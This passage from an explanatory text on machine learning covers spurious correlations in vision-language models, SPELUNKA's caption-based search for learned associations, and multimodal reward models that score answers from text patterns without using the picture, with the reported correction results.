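Newer models still make such errors. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (preprint, August 2026) reports scores for three open models on a test that asks whether an object is in a picture. The pictures fall into four groups, according to whether the object is present and whether its usual surroundings are present. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the correction the preprint proposes.

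| | Average, before | Worst group, before | Average, after | Worst group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.4 | 32.0 | 77.5 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7 | 46.3 | 82.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8 | 47.5 | 77.2 | 59.2 |

The correction trains the model on pictures that show the object without its usual surroundings, and lowers the probability of answering "yes" for pictures that show the surroundings without the object. The same procedure sorted the training and test pictures, so the test favours the correction, much as Waterbirds favours AutoBackSwap. The scores before correction do not have this problem, but they come from small models and are weak evidence about the largest systems of 2026.

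All these tests need a right answer for each picture. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, search for associations without one. They give a model a query such as "person" and a collection of pictures of people, and take the $k$ pictures that the model ranks highest. A second model captions every picture, and a language model lists the things that the captions mention. For each thing $e$, such as a smile, they calculate

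$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top-}k}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

where $p$ is the share of captions that mention $e$. A large positive value means that the model associates $e$ with the query.

Captions contain errors. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a caption mentions $e$ when it is in the picture, and $\beta$ the probability that a caption mentions $e$ when it is not. Parent and colleagues show that the measured difference is, on average, $(\alpha - \beta)$ times the true difference, so it has the right sign if $\alpha > \beta$. This assumes that the error rates are the same for the top pictures as for the rest. Suppose instead that half of the pictures in both sets show a smile, but the captions mention 90% of the smiles in the top pictures and only 70% in the whole collection. The measured difference would be 10 percentage points, although the true difference is zero.

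Parent and colleagues repeated the search on a second set of faces to check whether the associations came from the models and not from the first collection. Of the 15 associations they could compare, 14 kept their sign, though some became very small. They also tested the method on Waterbirds and on data with a planted greyscale bias, where the right answer is known.

### Reward models that ignore the picture

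Shortcuts also matter outside object recognition. A *reward model* scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its answers. A multimodal reward model takes a picture, a question and an answer as input. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one.

*The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained each such model on one of three datasets and tested it on all three. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on new pairs from the training dataset and 68.1% across the six combinations where the training and test datasets differed. Guessing would score 50%.

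The invariant feature here is whether an answer is right and helpful given the picture. The background is any pattern in the text that marks the preferred answer in one dataset but not in another. In POVID, for example, the rejected answers are correct answers with false details inserted, and the wording of these details distinguishes the rejected answers from the preferred ones. A reward model trained and tested on POVID without pictures was 99.5% accurate.

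Length is another such pattern. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of the pairs in POVID, 59.8% in VLFeedback and 67.8% in RLHF-V, so the link between length and preference reverses between datasets, as the link between colour and label does in Colored MNIST. Length is only part of the problem, because models given no pictures remained accurate when Li and colleagues balanced length.

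Their correction trains a second copy of the model on the text alone. Let $L$ be the main model's loss on a pair of answers and $L_{\text{text}}$ the loss of the text-only copy. The main model's training then weights the pair by

$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L + L_{\text{text}}}$$

Suppose the main model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.7. The weight is 0.03 if the text-only copy gives that answer 0.99, and 0.82 if the copy gives it 0.2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the preferred answer is hard to predict from the text alone. LfF uses the same idea for images, and neither method needs labels for the spurious feature. But mislabelled pairs may also gain weight, since the text-only copy tends to disagree with their labels.

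Accuracy over the six shifted combinations rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training datasets fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%. Li and colleagues did not plant a spurious correlation, but they controlled the training data and compared two ways of learning from them, so the results are evidence about the training method. Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so pretraining does not explain the difference.

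The correction also affected which answers the reward models selected. Li and colleagues had a vision-language model write 64 answers to each question in MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, and used a reward model to pick one. Without selection, the score was 43.4. The standard reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered it to 39.9, and the corrected one raised it to 44.5.
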